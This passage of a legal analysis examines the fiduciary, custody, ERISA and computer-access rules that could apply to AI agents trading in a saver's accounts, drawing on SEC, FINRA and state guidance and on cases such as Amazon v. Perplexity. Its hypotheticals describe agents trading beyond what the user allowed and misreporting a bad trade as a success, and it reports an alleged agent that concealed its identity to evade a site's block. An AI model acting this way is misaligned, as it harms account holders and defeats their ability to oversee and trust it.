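Suppose Dana approves a switch into a bond fund on Monday, and on Friday the fund announces that it will double its fee. If Dana's agent only makes recommendations, and courts hold its provider to the standard for a non-discretionary broker, nobody has to tell Dana about the increase. If the agent has discretion, the provider would have to make sure the agent notices the new fee and responds, because Dana asked it to cut fees. Software can easily check a fund's fee every day. It is less clear that a provider could meet the duty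 to explain risks "forthrightly" by having the same agent write the explanation, since an agent that misjudges a risk when trading may also misjudge it when describing the trade.

A company that counts as an investment adviser owes more. The SEC set out the adviser's fiduciary duty in an interpretation, IA-5248. According to Vedder Price's *The New Standards for Investor Protection* (2019), the interpretation divides that duty into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty, and what they require depends on the scope of the relationship.

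The duty of care has three main parts. The adviser must give advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives. If it chooses which broker carries out the trades, it must seek the best execution it can. It must also monitor the client's investments throughout the relationship, as often as the agreed service requires. Under the duty of loyalty, the adviser may not put its own interests ahead of the client's, and it must disclose its conflicts of interest fully and fairly enough for the client to give informed consent.

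The duty to understand the client's objectives would require the provider to ask Dana, before trading, about the points the instruction leaves open, such as whether a lower fee is worth a tax bill. If a fund company paid the provider whenever the agent bought a particular fund, the provider would have to disclose those payments. Because Dana wants the mix maintained indefinitely, the provider would also have to keep monitoring it.

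The SEC expects the duties to be heaviest in relationships like this one. The closing part of IA-5248 contrasts an adviser that gives an ordinary investor comprehensive, discretionary and ongoing advice with one that serves an institution under a detailed contract. Both are fiduciaries, but their specific obligations are "significantly different". Morgan Lewis' *In Focus Deciphering the SEC's Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* points out that this flexible standard lets advisers fit controls to their business and also gives SEC staff a lot of room to interpret it. That makes it hard for a company launching a new kind of agent to know in advance how much monitoring is enough.

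Advisers are fiduciaries even without discretion, though discretion increases what their duty requires. The view that duties begin with discretion therefore describes the law for brokers better than the law for advisers.

In the EU, a firm that manages a portfolio must make sure that each investment is suitable for the client and falls within the client's mandate. ESMA notes that copy trading makes this difficult because the trader who picks the investments never sees the results of the clients' suitability assessments. ESMA still holds the managing firm responsible and expects it to select the traders, evaluate what they do and keep the copied trades within each client's limits. A firm that obtained its trading decisions from another company's AI model would be in much the same position, and could not excuse an unsuitable trade on the grounds that the model had no information about Dana.

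### Newsletters that traded for their readers

Most companies that develop AI models are not brokers, so the SEC's test for brokers does not apply to them directly. They owe an adviser's duties only if they are advisers. The Supreme Court considered who counts as an adviser in a case about Christopher Lowe. The SEC had revoked Lowe's registration as an adviser after he was convicted of several crimes, and it tried to stop him when he kept publishing investment newsletters.

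Justice Stevens wrote the 1985 opinion in Lowe's favor in *Lowe v. SEC*. The Advisers Act excludes publishers of genuine financial publications with a general and regular circulation, and Lowe's newsletters qualified for that exclusion. The Act is meant for people who give personalized advice suited to a client's concerns, but Lowe sent every subscriber the same content.

Newsletter publishers later began to offer trading as well. From 2003, Terry's Tips, a Vermont newsletter about options, let subscribers sign up for "auto-trading". A subscriber opened a brokerage account with at least $5,000 and authorized the broker to accept the newsletter's instructions. Terry's Tips sent trading alerts to the broker, and subscribers usually learned of a trade only after it happened. The SEC, which sued for fraud, said more than 1,200 clients invested this way. It alleged that Terry's Tips promised on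 its website annualized returns of over 100 percent in most market conditions while clients were losing between 60 and 100 percent of their money.

Terry's Tips replied that it was a publisher, like Lowe. In *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Terry's Tips, Inc*, Judge Sessions (2006) refused to dismiss the case. The newsletter alone would have fallen within the exclusion for publishers. But the SEC had also alleged that staff advised individual subscribers by phone and email about the risk of each strategy, which one suited their objectives and when to switch. Because subscribers paid extra for auto-trading, this advice could count as personalized advice for compensation.

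The case supports the view that duties begin with discretion less strongly than it appears to. The company traded in its customers' accounts without asking them, but Sessions relied on its personalized advice, not the automatic trades. The court decided only that the SEC's claims could go ahead, and the parties then settled, so it never ruled on whether auto-trading alone makes a publisher an adviser. The SEC's *Terry's Tips and Terry F. Allen* (2006) reports that the company's founder had to give up $100,000 and pay a $120,000 penalty. Vermont separately found that he had failed to register as an adviser and to disclose that brokers were paying for the clients he sent them.

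The SEC has gone further than the court did. The same month, it sanctioned another newsletter publisher as an unregistered adviser, according to the law firm Cahill's *In the Matter of Weiss Research* (2006). In its investor alert *All About Auto-Trading* (2009), the agency wrote that it generally considers newsletter publishers that also engage in auto-trading to be investment advisers. The agency added that the alert is not a legal interpretation, so it shows what the SEC's staff think but would carry little weight in court.

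FINRA's *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities* (2025) describes auto-trading as a third party sending instructions directly to an investor's brokerage account for immediate execution. That also fairly describes what an AI agent does through MCP. FINRA warns about unregistered apps, some of which falsely claim to use AI, and advises investors to be careful about giving such companies their passwords. It adds that registered firms offering auto-trading must put the client's best interest first.

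An AI agent resembles Lowe's newsletter less than Terry's Tips did, because it reads Dana's balances, applies Dana's target and produces an order that fits only Dana's account. Publishers can offer some customization without becoming advisers. In 2024, a federal court in New York ruled for Seeking Alpha, an investment website whose subscription service had customizable features. But lawyers writing on Mondaq (2024) warned operators of auto-trading platforms to stay vigilant after that decision. If giving personalized advice makes a company an adviser, an agent's provider could already be one at level 0, before the agent has any discretion. The provider could still answer that Dana pays a monthly fee for a general-purpose model, not for investment advice.

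### When no person chose the trade

The main objection to using discretion as the test is that the test was designed for people. When a human broker picks a stock for Dana, someone has made a decision. When Dana's agent picks the stock, nobody at the provider has looked at the account, and Dana has never heard of the company. The provider can say that its software only followed Dana's instruction, while Dana can say that the instruction never mentioned that stock. The Husch Blackwell lawyers on LexBlog consider it an open question whether a fully autonomous system gives investment advice at all, and they expect that the SEC may answer it case by case through enforcement.

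Traditional trading software raised this problem less. With a stop-loss order, for example, the customer has made the decision in advance. A language model given a broad goal may make different trades on different days, and its developer may not be able to predict them. A rule based on discretion therefore has to specify how broad the goal can be before duties begin, and companies will have an incentive to exploit that limit. A provider could show Dana a page of pre-filled parameters that rule out almost nothing, then claim that every trade was within limits she had set.

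Supporters of the view can reply that a regulator needs to know only what Dana decided, not how the agent reached its decision. The CFTC's rule for futures brokers, for example, depends on whether the customer specified the contract and the amount. If Dana specified neither, Dana did not make the decision, whether a broker or a language model filled the gap. The same approach covers the page of pre-filled parameters, since a regulator could ask whether Dana, knowing the market prices, could have worked out the order from the instruction alone.

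ESMA has already applied similar reasoning to software. In its 2012 example, an outside trader sent signals and a website's program turned them into orders, so nobody at the website chose the trades. ESMA still found that the website exercised investment discretion "by automatically executing the trade signals of third parties." A company that automatically executes a language model's output does something very similar, and it often has more control over the model than the website had over the trader.

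This is a good way to tell whether anyone other than Dana has discretion, but it does not always identify who does. The website in ESMA's example had agreed with its clients to place orders for them. The developer of a general-purpose model has usually agreed only to supply the model, and may not know that Dana is using it to trade. If Dana runs an open-source agent on a home computer, there may be no company that owes the duties, however much discretion the software has.

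Discretion is also a poor test for an agent that can trade but lacks permission to, as when Dana shares a password but asks only for recommendations. Under the CFTC's definition, a company that supplied such an agent would not be directing a futures account, because the client has not authorized it to trade. Under FINRA's rule, a brokerage firm would have no discretionary account to review. The SEC's phrase "ability or authority" could support a different result, since a company that stores Dana's password can trade without consulting Dana. But the phrase comes from a footnote about brokers who are responsible for a customer's trading decisions, and Dana has not given the agent that responsibility. On the stricter reading, the company would have no duty to supervise the agent's trading until the agent had made a trade Dana never allowed.

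## The view that duties begin with access to the account

A company that stores Dana's retirement-plan password can empty the account whether or not Dana has asked it to trade. The access view holds that the company's duties should begin when it receives the password, because precautions against theft work only if they are in place beforehand. Suppose 10,000 people with $180,000 each share their passwords with one provider and ask only for advice. The provider has no discretion over their accounts and nobody has lost any money, but anyone who breaks into its password database can reach $1.8 billion.

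Dana cannot check how the provider stores passwords or which employees can read them. The provider can, and it can also reduce the danger by asking for less access. It has more reason to do so if access brings duties. A test based on access is also easier to apply than one based on discretion, because a regulator has to find out what the credential permits, but not whether Dana or the software made a particular decision.

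### The custody rule

The SEC already applies this approach to investment advisers through Rule 206(4)-2, the custody rule, which covers advisers that are registered with the SEC or required to be. The SEC adopted the rule in 1962 and strengthened it in 2009, after Bernard Madoff, who controlled his clients' money, ran a $60 billion fraud.

Under the rule, an adviser that keeps a client's money or investments, even through someone else, has custody. So does one with "any authority to obtain possession of them", even if it never uses that authority. Custody includes any arrangement that lets the adviser withdraw a client's assets by instructing the custodian, such as a general power of attorney. It also includes any position, such as trustee, that gives the adviser or its staff access to the assets.

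An adviser's power to trade generally does not count as custody. Under the SEC's *Investment Advisers Act of 1940* (2017), a staff letter to an industry group, the test is whether the adviser can dispose of assets "for any purpose other than authorized trading". The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Custody Rule Traps for the Unwary* (2019) explains that in most trades the custodian releases cash only when securities of the agreed price arrive, and releases securities only when the cash arrives, so the adviser has no chance to take either. SEC staff have worried about trades that don't settle this way, but they have not said definitively whether the power to make them amounts to custody.

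The SEC's *Staff Responses to Questions About the Custody Rule* (2017) covers a situation almost exactly like Dana's, in which an adviser has the ID and password to a client's pension account in order to rebalance it. The staff answer that the adviser has custody if the password allows the adviser to withdraw assets or transfer them to an account that is not in the client's name, even if the adviser only uses it to rebalance.

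An adviser cannot avoid custody by promising not to withdraw anything. In 2017, SEC staff took the view that an adviser has custody if the client's agreement with the custodian lets the adviser withdraw assets, even if the adviser's own contract with the client forbids it. The staff relaxed this position in 2018 for advisers that have no reason to know what the custodian's agreement permits and did not choose the custodian. But an adviser that stores a client's password can easily find out what the password allows. By the same reasoning, Dana could not prevent custody by telling the agent only to look at the account.

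An adviser with custody must take several steps, which the SEC sets out in an enforcement order, the SEC's *In the Matter of Munakata Associates LLC* (2025):

- Keep the assets with a qualified custodian, such as a bank or a broker.
- Notify the client in writing of any account it opens there for the client.
- Have a reasonable basis for believing that the custodian sends the client a statement at least every quarter.
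- Hire an independent accountant to verify the assets once a year, at a time the accountant chooses and does not announce.

The first of these "surprise examinations" must take place within six months, and the accountant must file a certificate with the SEC within 120 days of the examination date. An adviser that has custody and skips these steps commits a "fraudulent, deceptive, or manipulative act" under the rule, even if no client loses money.

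For an account like Dana's, the first three steps would require little new work, since a custodian already holds the assets and presumably sends statements. The examination is the expensive part. The SEC's *Rule 206(4)-2 (2025) Supporting Statement* (2025) estimates that 1,875 advisers need one, and that it costs a small adviser about $15,000 a year and a medium-sized one about $30,000, assuming that only 5 percent of their clients have given them this kind of access. Advisers that hold all their clients' assets themselves, or through an affiliate, pay about $183,000. The SEC assumes such an adviser has about 10,000 clients, so the cost is about $18 per client. A large AI provider could probably absorb the $183,000, but a start-up with 50 customers could not.

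### Limits that avoid custody

Most advisers would rather narrow their access than pay for an examination, and SEC staff have described several ways to do so. The table applies them to an adviser working for Dana.

| What the adviser can do | Custody? | Surprise examination? |
|---|---|---|
| Log in with a password that allows withdrawals | Yes | Yes |
| Log in to switch funds, with no way to withdraw money or move it out of Dana's name | No | No |
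| Move money between Dana's own accounts, with written authorization that meets the staff's conditions | No | No |
| Have money sent to Dana's address on file, with written authorization but no power to change the address or open accounts | No | No |
| Send money to someone Dana has named, choosing the amount or the date | Yes | No, if seven conditions are met |
| Send a fixed amount to someone Dana has named, on dates Dana has set | No | No |
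| Deduct its own fee from the account | Yes | No, if this is the only reason for custody |

The address matters because an adviser who could change it could have Dana's money mailed anywhere. The staff make an exception if the adviser reasonably believes that the custodian will send a notice to the old address whenever the address changes. A full password may well let an agent change the address, so an agent that only sends money to Dana could still give its provider custody.

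The seven conditions come from the 2017 letter, which concerned standing instructions to pay a third party. The industry group argued that an adviser following such an instruction does not have custody. SEC staff disagreed, but said they would not recommend enforcement against an adviser for lacking an examination if the client and custodian kept enough control. The client must sign an instruction to the custodian that gives the payee's name and either an address or account number, and must authorize the adviser in writing to direct the transfers. The client must also be able to change or cancel the instruction. The custodian must verify the instruction, notify the client after every transfer, and confirm the arrangement in writing at the start and once a year. The adviser must have no power to change the payee's details, and must keep records showing that the payee is not related to the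 adviser.

If Dana's bank had followed these conditions, the agent could have sent money only to the roofer's account, which would have prevented the mistaken $900 payment to a stranger with a similar name. The agent could still have paid too much or too soon, but Dana would at least have known who had the money. However, the custodian has to do much of the work, and an adviser can't impose these limits if the custodian offers only a full login.

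### Warnings about passwords

SEC staff published their answer about pension passwords in 2010. In 2013, SEC examiners warned about advisers who still managed portfolios by logging in with clients' personal usernames and passwords "without restriction", according to Mondaq's *SEC Adviser Examinations Focus on Custody Rule Compliance*. The examiners listed this among the situations in which advisers had failed to recognize that they had custody.

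The SEC's *The Five Most Frequent Compliance Topics* (February 2017) draws on more than 1,000 examinations over two years and includes custody among the five topics. It again describes advisers who may have overlooked that having clients' passwords gave them custody, and others who overlooked powers of attorney.

Todd Cipperman, a compliance consultant, said in InvestmentNews' *Got client passwords?* (2017) that advisers held passwords because they didn't want to keep going back to clients for authorization. Dana might give a password to an AI agent for the same reason. Cipperman added that advisers "generally don't take the news well" when they learn about the rule, because they want neither to withdraw the service nor to pay for the audit. Another consultant pointed to a cheaper solution that some custodians offer, which is to let the client create a separate login for the adviser that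 shows the account but cannot control the assets, much like a read-only token.

These warnings are the views of SEC staff. The commissioners have neither approved nor rejected the staff's answers, and a court would not have to follow them. State securities regulators have also issued notices about platforms that log in to clients' retirement accounts.

### A penalty without a theft

The SEC has punished an adviser for skipping the examination even though it did not allege that anyone took a client's money. Munakata Associates, a firm in Rye, New York, had 11 clients and about $64 million under management in early 2025. Its president was its only principal and its chief compliance officer, so nobody else at the firm could check what the president did with clients' accounts.

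The president had three kinds of access, and the SEC found that each gave the firm custody:

- The president was a co-trustee of two trusts that were clients, and could act without the other trustees.
- The president could sign for four clients' accounts, with the same power as the owner to tell the broker where to deliver the assets.
- The president held powers of attorney over five clients' accounts, which included the power to make unlimited gifts from the account to anyone, "including the agent himself or herself".

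The firm arranged no surprise examinations from 2018 through 2024. In August 2025, it agreed to a $50,000 penalty and an order to stop violating the rule, without admitting or denying the findings. At the SEC's current estimate for a small adviser, seven annual examinations would have cost about $105,000, so the penalty was less than half of what the firm may have saved. Each examination would have cost almost $1,400 per client.

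The case supports the access view's central claim, since the SEC based the violation on what the president could do. It gives weaker support for treating a password as custody, because Munakata's president had formal legal powers that clients had signed over, and the order did not involve a shared password.

### Posing as the customer

Two FINRA cases concern how a person gets into an account, even when the customer wants the transaction. Lofchie's *FINRA Suspends Broker for Impersonating Customers* describes the first, in which a broker pretended to be 14 customers on 22 phone calls to the broker's own firm. The broker made the calls to help transfer the customers' accounts or, in some cases, to move money to their bank accounts. The customers had agreed to the transfers, but none had given the broker permission to impersonate them. FINRA suspended the broker for 45 days and fined the broker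 $5,000.

Lofchie asks whether that was enough for "what is effectively a fraud". FINRA gave the broker who traded without written authorization an equally long suspension and twice the fine.

The broker in the second case had better evidence of consent. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Suspends Broker for Forging Customer Signatures*, this broker electronically signed nine documents for four customers without their permission and eight documents for eight customers with their permission. All the documents related to transactions the customers had authorized, and no customer complained. FINRA still treated the signatures as forged. It suspended the broker for three months and imposed a $5,000 fine, payable later, for violating its rules on honest conduct and accurate records.

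A customer who consents to a transfer has not consented to someone posing as the customer to arrange it. The second case goes further, because FINRA objected even to signatures that the customers had allowed. The brokerage firm also has an interest in a genuine signature, because it relies on the signature to know whom it is dealing with and has to be able to produce accurate records later.

An AI agent that logs in with Dana's password does much the same thing as the broker on the phone. Dana may want the fund switched, and may even have agreed to let the agent log in as Dana, but the retirement plan's custodian still believes Dana is at the keyboard. A delegation token would let the agent make the same switch under its own name. FINRA's rules would not apply to most AI providers, and neither broker used software. The cases show how a regulator treats impersonation by people it supervises,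 but they don't establish that a user who shares a password has done anything wrong.

### Control over pension money

Most companies that develop AI models are not registered advisers, so the custody rule does not apply to them either. Dana's retirement plan may bring them under a different law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which covers most pension plans that private employers run. ERISA can make a company a fiduciary because of what it does, whatever its contract calls it.

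Under Section 3(21)(A), a person can become a fiduciary, among other ways, by exercising "discretionary authority or discretionary control" over the management of a plan or "any authority or control" over the management or disposition of its assets. Congress included the word "discretionary" only in the first of these, so on a literal reading, a person who moves plan money can be a fiduciary without having any discretion.

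Federal appeals courts have often held that control over a benefit plan's assets makes someone a fiduciary under ERISA, even without discretion over those assets. In *Chao v. Day* (2006), an insurance broker took money from benefit plans to buy insurance, kept it and gave the plans fake policies. He argued that he was not a fiduciary because he had no discretion over the money. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because the part of ERISA's fiduciary definition that covers assets does not require discretion. In *IT Corp. v. General American Life Insurance* (1997), the Ninth Circuit held that a claims processor had control over a health plan's assets because it had the right to write checks on the plan's account, although its contract described its role as clerical.

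Other decisions limit when control over assets creates fiduciary duties. In *Beddall v. State Street Bank* (1998), airline pilots sued the bank, their pension plan's trustee, over investments that a separate manager had chosen. The First Circuit ruled for the bank, reasoning that physical control of assets and mechanical administrative tasks are generally not enough to make someone a fiduciary. A company is also a fiduciary only to the extent of its control, so a claims processor that can write checks does not become responsible for how the plan invests.

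Suppose Dana tells the agent to move $4,800 from a named stock fund to a named bond fund, and the agent enters the order. The agent's provider could fairly call that a mechanical task. The provider has a much weaker argument if Dana says only "cut fees" and the agent sells the expensive fund and picks another, because the agent has disposed of plan assets in a way Dana did not specify. The provider might still argue that the software was Dana's instrument, so Dana exercised the control. ERISA gives that argument some support, since it generally protects fiduciaries of plans like Dana's from liability for losses that result from a participant's own control over the account. But that protection fits poorly when the participant never saw the trade.

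ERISA generally makes a person a fiduciary only if they "exercise" authority or control over the assets, whereas under the custody rule an adviser can have custody through a power it never uses. A provider that stores Dana's password and never acts on it would probably not be an ERISA fiduciary on that basis alone. A provider that is a fiduciary must go well beyond safekeeping. It must act prudently and solely in the interest of the plan's participants, and must personally make good any losses its breach causes. Those would include losses from a careless switch between funds, even if nothing was stolen.

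### What safekeeping leaves out

The main objection to basing duties on access is that custody rules target theft and do little to address bad decisions. Suppose Dana wants 60 percent of a $180,000 stock and bond portfolio in stocks and gives an agent full access to it. The agent sells everything because cash has the lowest fees, and Dana then misses a 10 percent rise in the market. The custodian will list the cash correctly on its statement and the accountant will confirm that it is there, but neither has to ask why Dana no longer owns any stocks.

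The rule's checks are also slow for software. A criminal who hijacks the agent could send the money abroad the same day, while the surprise examination might be eleven months away. Annual examinations are better at catching someone like Madoff, who had to hide missing money for years.

People who favor the access view can accept all this and still defend it for the risk it was meant to address. A bad trade usually leaves Dana with something, while a transfer to a thief may leave nothing. The cost of an examination also encourages advisers to give up the power to withdraw, which prevents such a transfer. Quarterly statements help with bad decisions too, because they come from the custodian. If an agent misjudges a trade and tells Dana it was a success, she can check the statement. An adviser's duty to protect assets also does not depend entirely on custody. According to Winston & Strawn, SEC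 staff wrote in 2019 that advisers must safeguard client assets and review their internal controls "[a]part from the Custody Rule".

The view gives different results at the two highest levels of permission. At level 3, even a provider that is a registered adviser probably doesn't have custody of the $5,000 in the separate account, because its token doesn't let it withdraw the money. Any duty to choose sensible trades would have to come from its discretion over them.

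The SEC has considered changing that result. In 2023, it proposed a broader rule that would have made discretionary trading authority an explicit trigger (the law firm Katten, *SEC Proposes Amendments to the Custody Rule*). The industry objected strongly, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 (Bressler, *Custody Rule or Perhaps the Safeguarding Rule Is Back*). A new proposal from October 1, 2026 is instead meant to let advisers trade at their discretion without triggering the custody requirements (Shaw, 2026, *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading*). It deals largely with crypto-assets and is not final. Comments are due by December 7, 2026 (PolicyRisk, *Investment Advisers Get Rule Extension for Secure Client Funds*).

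Separating trading from withdrawals makes sense for most thefts, but a thief can also steal through trades. Someone who hijacks Dana's level 3 agent could have it buy a nearly worthless stock from the thief at a price the thief sets. The custodian would correctly release the $5,000 only when the shares arrived, and Dana would own the nearly worthless shares. A broker could reduce this risk by limiting the agent to widely traded funds.

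At level 4, a registered adviser has custody of the $180,000 in Dana's retirement plan from the day it receives her password, and it needs the annual examination. This is true even if Dana has asked only for recommendations, so the access view covers the case that tests based on discretion miss. If the provider is not an adviser and does not have to register as one, the custody rule does not apply to it. ERISA might make it a fiduciary, but probably only after its agent has moved some of the money.

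## The view that the account provider must also consent

On the consent view, an agent's provider needs permission from the account provider as well as the user, and it must stay out of the account if the account provider refuses. Robinhood gives that permission when Dana connects an agent through its MCP link. The custodian of her retirement plan has not agreed to let an agent in, and if she shares her password, the custodian may never learn that the agent exists.

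Custodians have good reasons to want to approve an agent's access. They watch for unusual logins, which may come from thieves, but such logins become a less reliable sign of theft if many customers let software log in for them. Custodians must also keep accurate records of who gave each order and monitor for money laundering, and both are harder if they don't know who is using the account. Dana may also have accepted terms that restrict sharing her password.

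The case for the user begins with Dana's ownership of the savings. *Democratizing access to 401(k) advice*, a policy statement from Pontera, a company that logs in to such accounts, points out that employers choose the retirement plan and that workers can't move their money until they change jobs or retire. Dana therefore can't switch to a custodian that allows agents if the current one refuses. A custodian could use a veto to keep out thieves or to keep out competitors, and Dana would find it hard to tell which it was doing.

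### How Pontera works

Pontera's platform lets financial advisers manage clients' 401(k)s, the most common workplace retirement plans in the US. Advisers call these accounts "held away" because the custodian holding them has no agreement with the adviser. Normally, an adviser can only read the statements and recommend changes for the client to make.

Pontera lets an adviser change the mix of funds in a client's account without ever seeing the password. The client gives Pontera the account's username and password. The adviser then views the account on Pontera's own website and chooses a new mix, and Pontera passes the instruction to the custodian.

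Many custodians also send a code to the client's phone at each login. The Michigan Department of Licensing and Regulatory Affairs says in its *Investment Advisor Held Away Account Access Advisory* that at least one such service encourages clients to replace their phone number with a "fake" one that forwards the code to both the adviser and the client. The department warns that if the codes go to the service instead of the client, the client may take longer to notice a break-in.

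Through Pontera, an adviser can view and rebalance the account but cannot withdraw or transfer money, change the beneficiaries or alter the client's contributions. Pontera also keeps a permanent record of everything the adviser does. For Dana, this would be much safer than giving the adviser her password.

But Pontera sets these limits, not the custodian. If Dana's password allows withdrawals, a thief who stole it from Pontera could log in on the custodian's website, where Pontera's limits don't apply. Pontera answers that it encrypts its data and that the accounting firm EY audits its security every year. It also argues that its limits keep advisers from having custody. Regulators in Michigan and Nebraska have told advisers not to rely on such marketing statements and to check what the agreements with the custodian and the platform permit.

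### What state regulators have told advisers

Washington State has objected most clearly to the practice. The state Department of Financial Institutions' *Notice Regarding the Use of Third-Party Platforms to Manage Held-Away Assets* (2025) applies a rule that lists unethical practices for investment advisers, including accessing a client's account with "the client's own unique identifying information", such as a username and password, and doing through someone else what the adviser may not do directly. The platform logs in as the client on the adviser's behalf, so the department concluded that using it is "likely a dishonest or unethical business practice".

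The department noted that custodians often don't know about the logins and that some have tried to block them. But as worded, the rule prohibits an adviser from posing as the client even if the custodian doesn't object and the client agrees. FINRA similarly punished the broker who impersonated willing customers on the phone. An adviser who logged in under a separate username issued by the custodian would not break the rule.

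Nebraska has a similar rule. The Nebraska Department of Banking and Finance's *Investment Adviser Use of Services to Manage, Trade, and Bill on Assets* describes the practice as "impersonating customers" and warns that it may void the protections that custodians give their customers. The department was still reviewing one platform when it issued the guidance. The Colorado Division of Securities' *Adviser Alert* (2025) told advisers to avoid platforms that ask clients to share their credentials in violation of the state's rules. Michigan's regulators listed many of the same risks but wrote that using such a platform "may or may not violate" state law, depending on the arrangement.

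In 2025, Texas and Rhode Island issued guidance that Pontera describes as more favorable to it. Kajal Patel, who leads the company's work with the states, calls the guidance a "common-sense bridge" in *Pontera turns to Washington insiders in a backdoor plan to shake loose* (Breen, 2026). Patel argues that the two states showed regulators can oversee the practice without a large new apparatus. Pontera has an obvious interest in this reading. The company also praised Delaware in a press release, but Delaware's Department of Justice told Breen that it does not support Pontera or endorse any company's services.

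These notices are guidance warning advisers how state officials read their rules. They don't find that a particular adviser broke the law or impose penalties, whereas the SEC's order against Munakata Associates did both. Washington's rule also has less force against large advisers, which register with the SEC instead of the state. It applies to them mainly when their conduct is fraudulent or deceptive.

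The rules cover advisers, so they would not stop Dana from giving her password to an AI agent whose provider isn't an adviser. But if giving personalized advice made the provider an adviser, Washington's rule could bar it from using her password even at level 0, because the rule concerns how an adviser gets into the account, whether or not it then trades.

### Fidelity's ban

Custodians can restrict access without waiting for regulators. In 2024, Fidelity barred its 401(k) participants from sharing passwords to let advisers manage their accounts through Pontera. Fidelity runs 401(k) accounts for about 33 million people, or 47 percent of all participants. It argued that it had a fiduciary duty to protect the employers that sponsor the plans from unauthorized access. In October 2025, Pontera's chief executive published an open letter that called the ban "an anti-competitive power grab".

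Pontera hasn't persuaded Fidelity to lift the ban. Breen reports that by June 2026, Pontera had turned to lobbying state regulators and hiring former officials. The broker Schwab, which holds some 401(k) assets, has also begun to resist password sharing on security grounds, though Pontera says Schwab has not blocked it completely. Meanwhile, the number of advisory firms that mentioned Pontera in their SEC filings rose from 251 in 2024 to 484 in 2025.

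Some advisers access accounts only with permission. Fidelity prefers to negotiate access with employers one plan at a time, and Absolute Capital, a rival of Pontera, works only with plans whose sponsors allow outside advisers. Absolute Capital's sales director told Breen that most plans now allow them. Requiring permission protects the custodian's records and still gives many savers a choice, but Dana's choice then depends on her employer. If the employer refuses, she has to go back to reading recommendations and making the trades herself.

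That may not be much of a hardship. Will Trout, an industry analyst, argues that savers rarely need to log in to a 401(k) and that advisers already consider these accounts in their planning. Dana could make the $4,800 switch from stocks to bonds herself in a few minutes. Trout's argument is weaker for someone who won't get around to logging in, and for an agent meant to check the account every day.

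### Safe-deposit boxes and houseguests

A company that enters an account over the account provider's objection may also break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization" and obtain information from it. A business can also sue under the Act if it loses at least $5,000 in a year. Congress didn't specify whose authorization counts when one person has an account on another's computer.

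Power Ventures, a start-up, ran a website that gathered a user's contacts from several social networks on one page. It ran a promotion that rewarded users for inviting friends and, with the users' permission, had invitations sent through Facebook. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter, but Power continued and worked around Facebook's attempts to block it.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for Facebook in *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually known as *Power Ventures*. It held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA, but that once the owner has explicitly revoked permission, a company can't use technical tricks or somebody else's help to get back in. Before Facebook's cease-and-desist letter arrived, Power could reasonably have thought that its users' consent was enough. The Supreme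 Court declined to hear Power's appeal in *Power Ventures, Inc. v. Facebook, Inc.* (2017).

*Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc* (2016), from Trading Secrets, recounts that the judges compared Power to someone who wants to borrow a friend's jewelry from a safe-deposit box. The friend has agreed, but the borrower brings a shotgun to the bank and the bank orders him out. He then needs permission from both the bank and the friend. The shotgun makes the bank's refusal easy to accept, but the court's rule would also let the bank turn away an unarmed borrower because it wanted to sell its own jewelry-collection service.

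Judge Stephen Reinhardt took the opposite view the same year, dissenting in a Ninth Circuit case about former employees who used a current employee's password to get data from their old firm. As The Volokh Conspiracy explains, he thought permission from either the computer's owner or a legitimate account holder should be enough. Techdirt's *Appeals Court Says That Sharing Passwords Can Violate Criminal Anti-Hacking Laws* quotes his argument that nobody would convict a man of breaking and entering if a houseguest had invited him in, even if the homeowner objected.

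Reinhardt was writing about criminal liability, where his argument is strongest. A homeowner who can't have the visitor convicted may still tell him to leave. Fidelity could likewise be entitled to block Pontera's logins even if Pontera commits no crime by logging in.

The law professor Orin Kerr proposes a more precise test in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016). He argues that authorization depends on shared understandings of what counts as trespass, as it does with physical property. Because these norms are still forming for computers, he says courts should choose the best rule for now. They should ask whether the owner requires authentication, such as a password, and if so, who gains access. Kerr considers that access unauthorized if it "is not by the authenticated user or his agent."

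Someone who borrows Dana's password is therefore authorized only while acting for Dana. Suppose she gives it to a company to rebalance her account. The company acts as her agent when it logs in to switch funds. If it logs in again that night to copy her contribution history and sell it to an insurer, it is acting for itself, and her password no longer makes the access lawful. If the custodian had approved the company, a rule based only on the custodian's consent would not protect Dana from this misuse, but this test would.

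The test has a practical weakness because the custodian can't tell the two logins apart. It also uses "agent" in the legal sense, which leaves out software. A court would have to either ask whether the AI agent's provider was acting for Dana or treat the login as Dana's own. The second approach became important when Amazon sued Perplexity.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that supported Perplexity in court, describes the browser, the Assistant and the AI models as separate parts. The browser and the Assistant run on the user's computer, and the models run on Perplexity's servers.

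Suppose Dana asks the Assistant to buy printer ink on Amazon. The browser loads Amazon's page as usual. The Assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as which product to click. The browser on Dana's computer then sends the click to Amazon. According to the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), Dana's Amazon password stays on her computer and never reaches Perplexity.

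Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and bar them from customers' accounts. Browsers normally identify themselves with a short piece of text called a user-agent string, but Comet's did not reveal that an agent was acting. The agent therefore looked to Amazon like the customer, which is impersonation in the technical sense.

In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) described an earlier dispute with Perplexity over a service that bought products through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon feared that customers would have trouble returning their purchases. It wrote that Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies settled on terms, then changed course with Comet. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that it blocked Comet on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity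 released a version that evaded the block within 24 hours. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed Comet's identifying text to get around Amazon.

Perplexity framed the dispute as one about customers' freedom. According to Payments Dive, it accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor, to have an assistant". EFF argued that Amazon, which sells its own AI shopping tools, was seeking a veto over how people use information on its website, most of which anyone can see without logging in, and that such vetoes would hurt competition. But EFF's point about public pages gives little support for agents' access to order histories and purchases, which require a login, and none for access to a retirement account.

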